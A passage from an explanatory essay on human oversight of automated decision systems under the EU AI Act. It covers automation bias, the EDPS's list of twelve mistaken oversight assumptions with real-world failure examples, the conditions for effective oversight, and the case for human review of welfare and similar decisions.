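This would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs that nobody was paying attention. The experts would also need to know what an unbiased decision would have been, and sometimes there is no agreed answer. In one example, a provider says that recruitment software treats women fairly if it selects them at 80 percent or more of the rate for men. An employer then invites three of ten women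 and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the employer may still judge it fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's percentage.

The Act names only one bias, so providers may have an incentive to make people override too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers and the people affected would be harmed when good outputs are rejected. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this because they consider a human mistake less serious than a machine taking over the decision. That choice is defensible, but the cleaner loses the same rent supplement whether a person or a machine makes the mistake.

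The Act's coverage also has a gap. A provider can decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply, although automation bias is a reason to doubt whether the review is proper. Some of these cases may fall under Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that such decisions can include a credit score on which a later human decision decisively depends. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system may comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions under Article 22.

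They want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be best, but doubt that lawmakers would require anything so costly. One way to run such a test would be to plant errors. Agencies could begin with the decisions that can deprive people of their income or home.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

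Rules like Article 14 can work only if several assumptions about machines and the people who supervise them are true. In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS describes twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or misleading, and gives an example of each.

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
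| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | 27 radiologists became less accurate when an AI misjudged mammograms |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
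| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic system |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Polish job counsellors lacked time and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians followed wrong advice that came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors lacked the time and information to challenge IBM's cancer adviser |
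| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a domestic violence score |
| Operators are able to do it | A safety driver was watching a television show when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets that rewarded the number of debts |

The list is useful because an agency can go through it before buying a system. The examples are weaker as evidence, since each describes a failure and none shows how often the assumption holds. Some also fit poorly. The exam regulator's advisers were not operators reviewing individual grades, and in most Robodebt cases no officer read the file.

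The EDPS also mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about independent judgement. The low number of overrides in Poland is ambiguous in the same way.

### Conditions for effective oversight

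According to Sterz and colleagues, to reduce a risk a person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The first two conditions resemble what Dobbe, following Leveson, requires of a controller. The third is a helpful addition because it includes attention. If a job is so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming, the person does not meet this condition, however good their intentions.

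*Keeping an Eye on AI* turns these conditions into practical questions for an organisation: whether the relevant information is available, whether people notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they can intervene, and whether a suitable intervention exists. In the city's office, the cleaner's missing payslip is a problem of availability, and a misread digit that nobody spots is a problem of detection. A caseworker who sees the holiday money twice but thinks it is a bonus has misinterpreted it. Each problem needs a different remedy, so these questions are more useful than telling staff to be vigilant.

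The framework also distinguishes between overseeing single decisions, overseeing the system over time, and checking that the organisation follows the law. A caseworker can correct the income recorded for one cleaner, but someone who sees many cases has to find the pattern and have the software changed. The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they can't show whether an office that completes the template wrongly refuses fewer people.

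### The case for keeping human review

In a 2024 guide, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci recommend barring people from interfering with tasks that a machine clearly does better, although accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Zerilli and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2019, when they suggested splitting tasks.

People need to be able to challenge a decision, and the EDPS wants them to receive explanations that let them do so. It also cites a proposal by Laux under which they could take the institution to court. A tenant who says that the register is out of date needs somebody who can listen, ask for evidence and change the result. This is a strong argument for human review after a complaint, but a weaker one for having a caseworker approve every letter beforehand. Review after a complaint also doesn't help tenants who never suspect a mistake.

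Responsibility is another reason. According to the 2024 guide, British officials act unlawfully if they follow a policy without considering the case before them, and unthinking reliance on an algorithm probably breaks the same principle. Sterz and colleagues argue that somebody who can change the outcome, understands the situation and controls their own actions is morally responsible for what they do. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to blame a caseworker who cannot see the payslip and has four minutes for the file. The EDPS warns that organisations may use such people as scapegoats. A person in the process has real responsibility only if the organisation gives them the means to exercise it.

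People may also know things that the data omit. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases. Allegheny County's screeners provided some evidence for this in how they handled faulty scores, but the argument depends on what the reviewer can find out. A caseworker who telephones the cleaner will learn in a minute that she gave up her Saturday job in the spring, but one who sees only the register's total has no more information about her than the software has.
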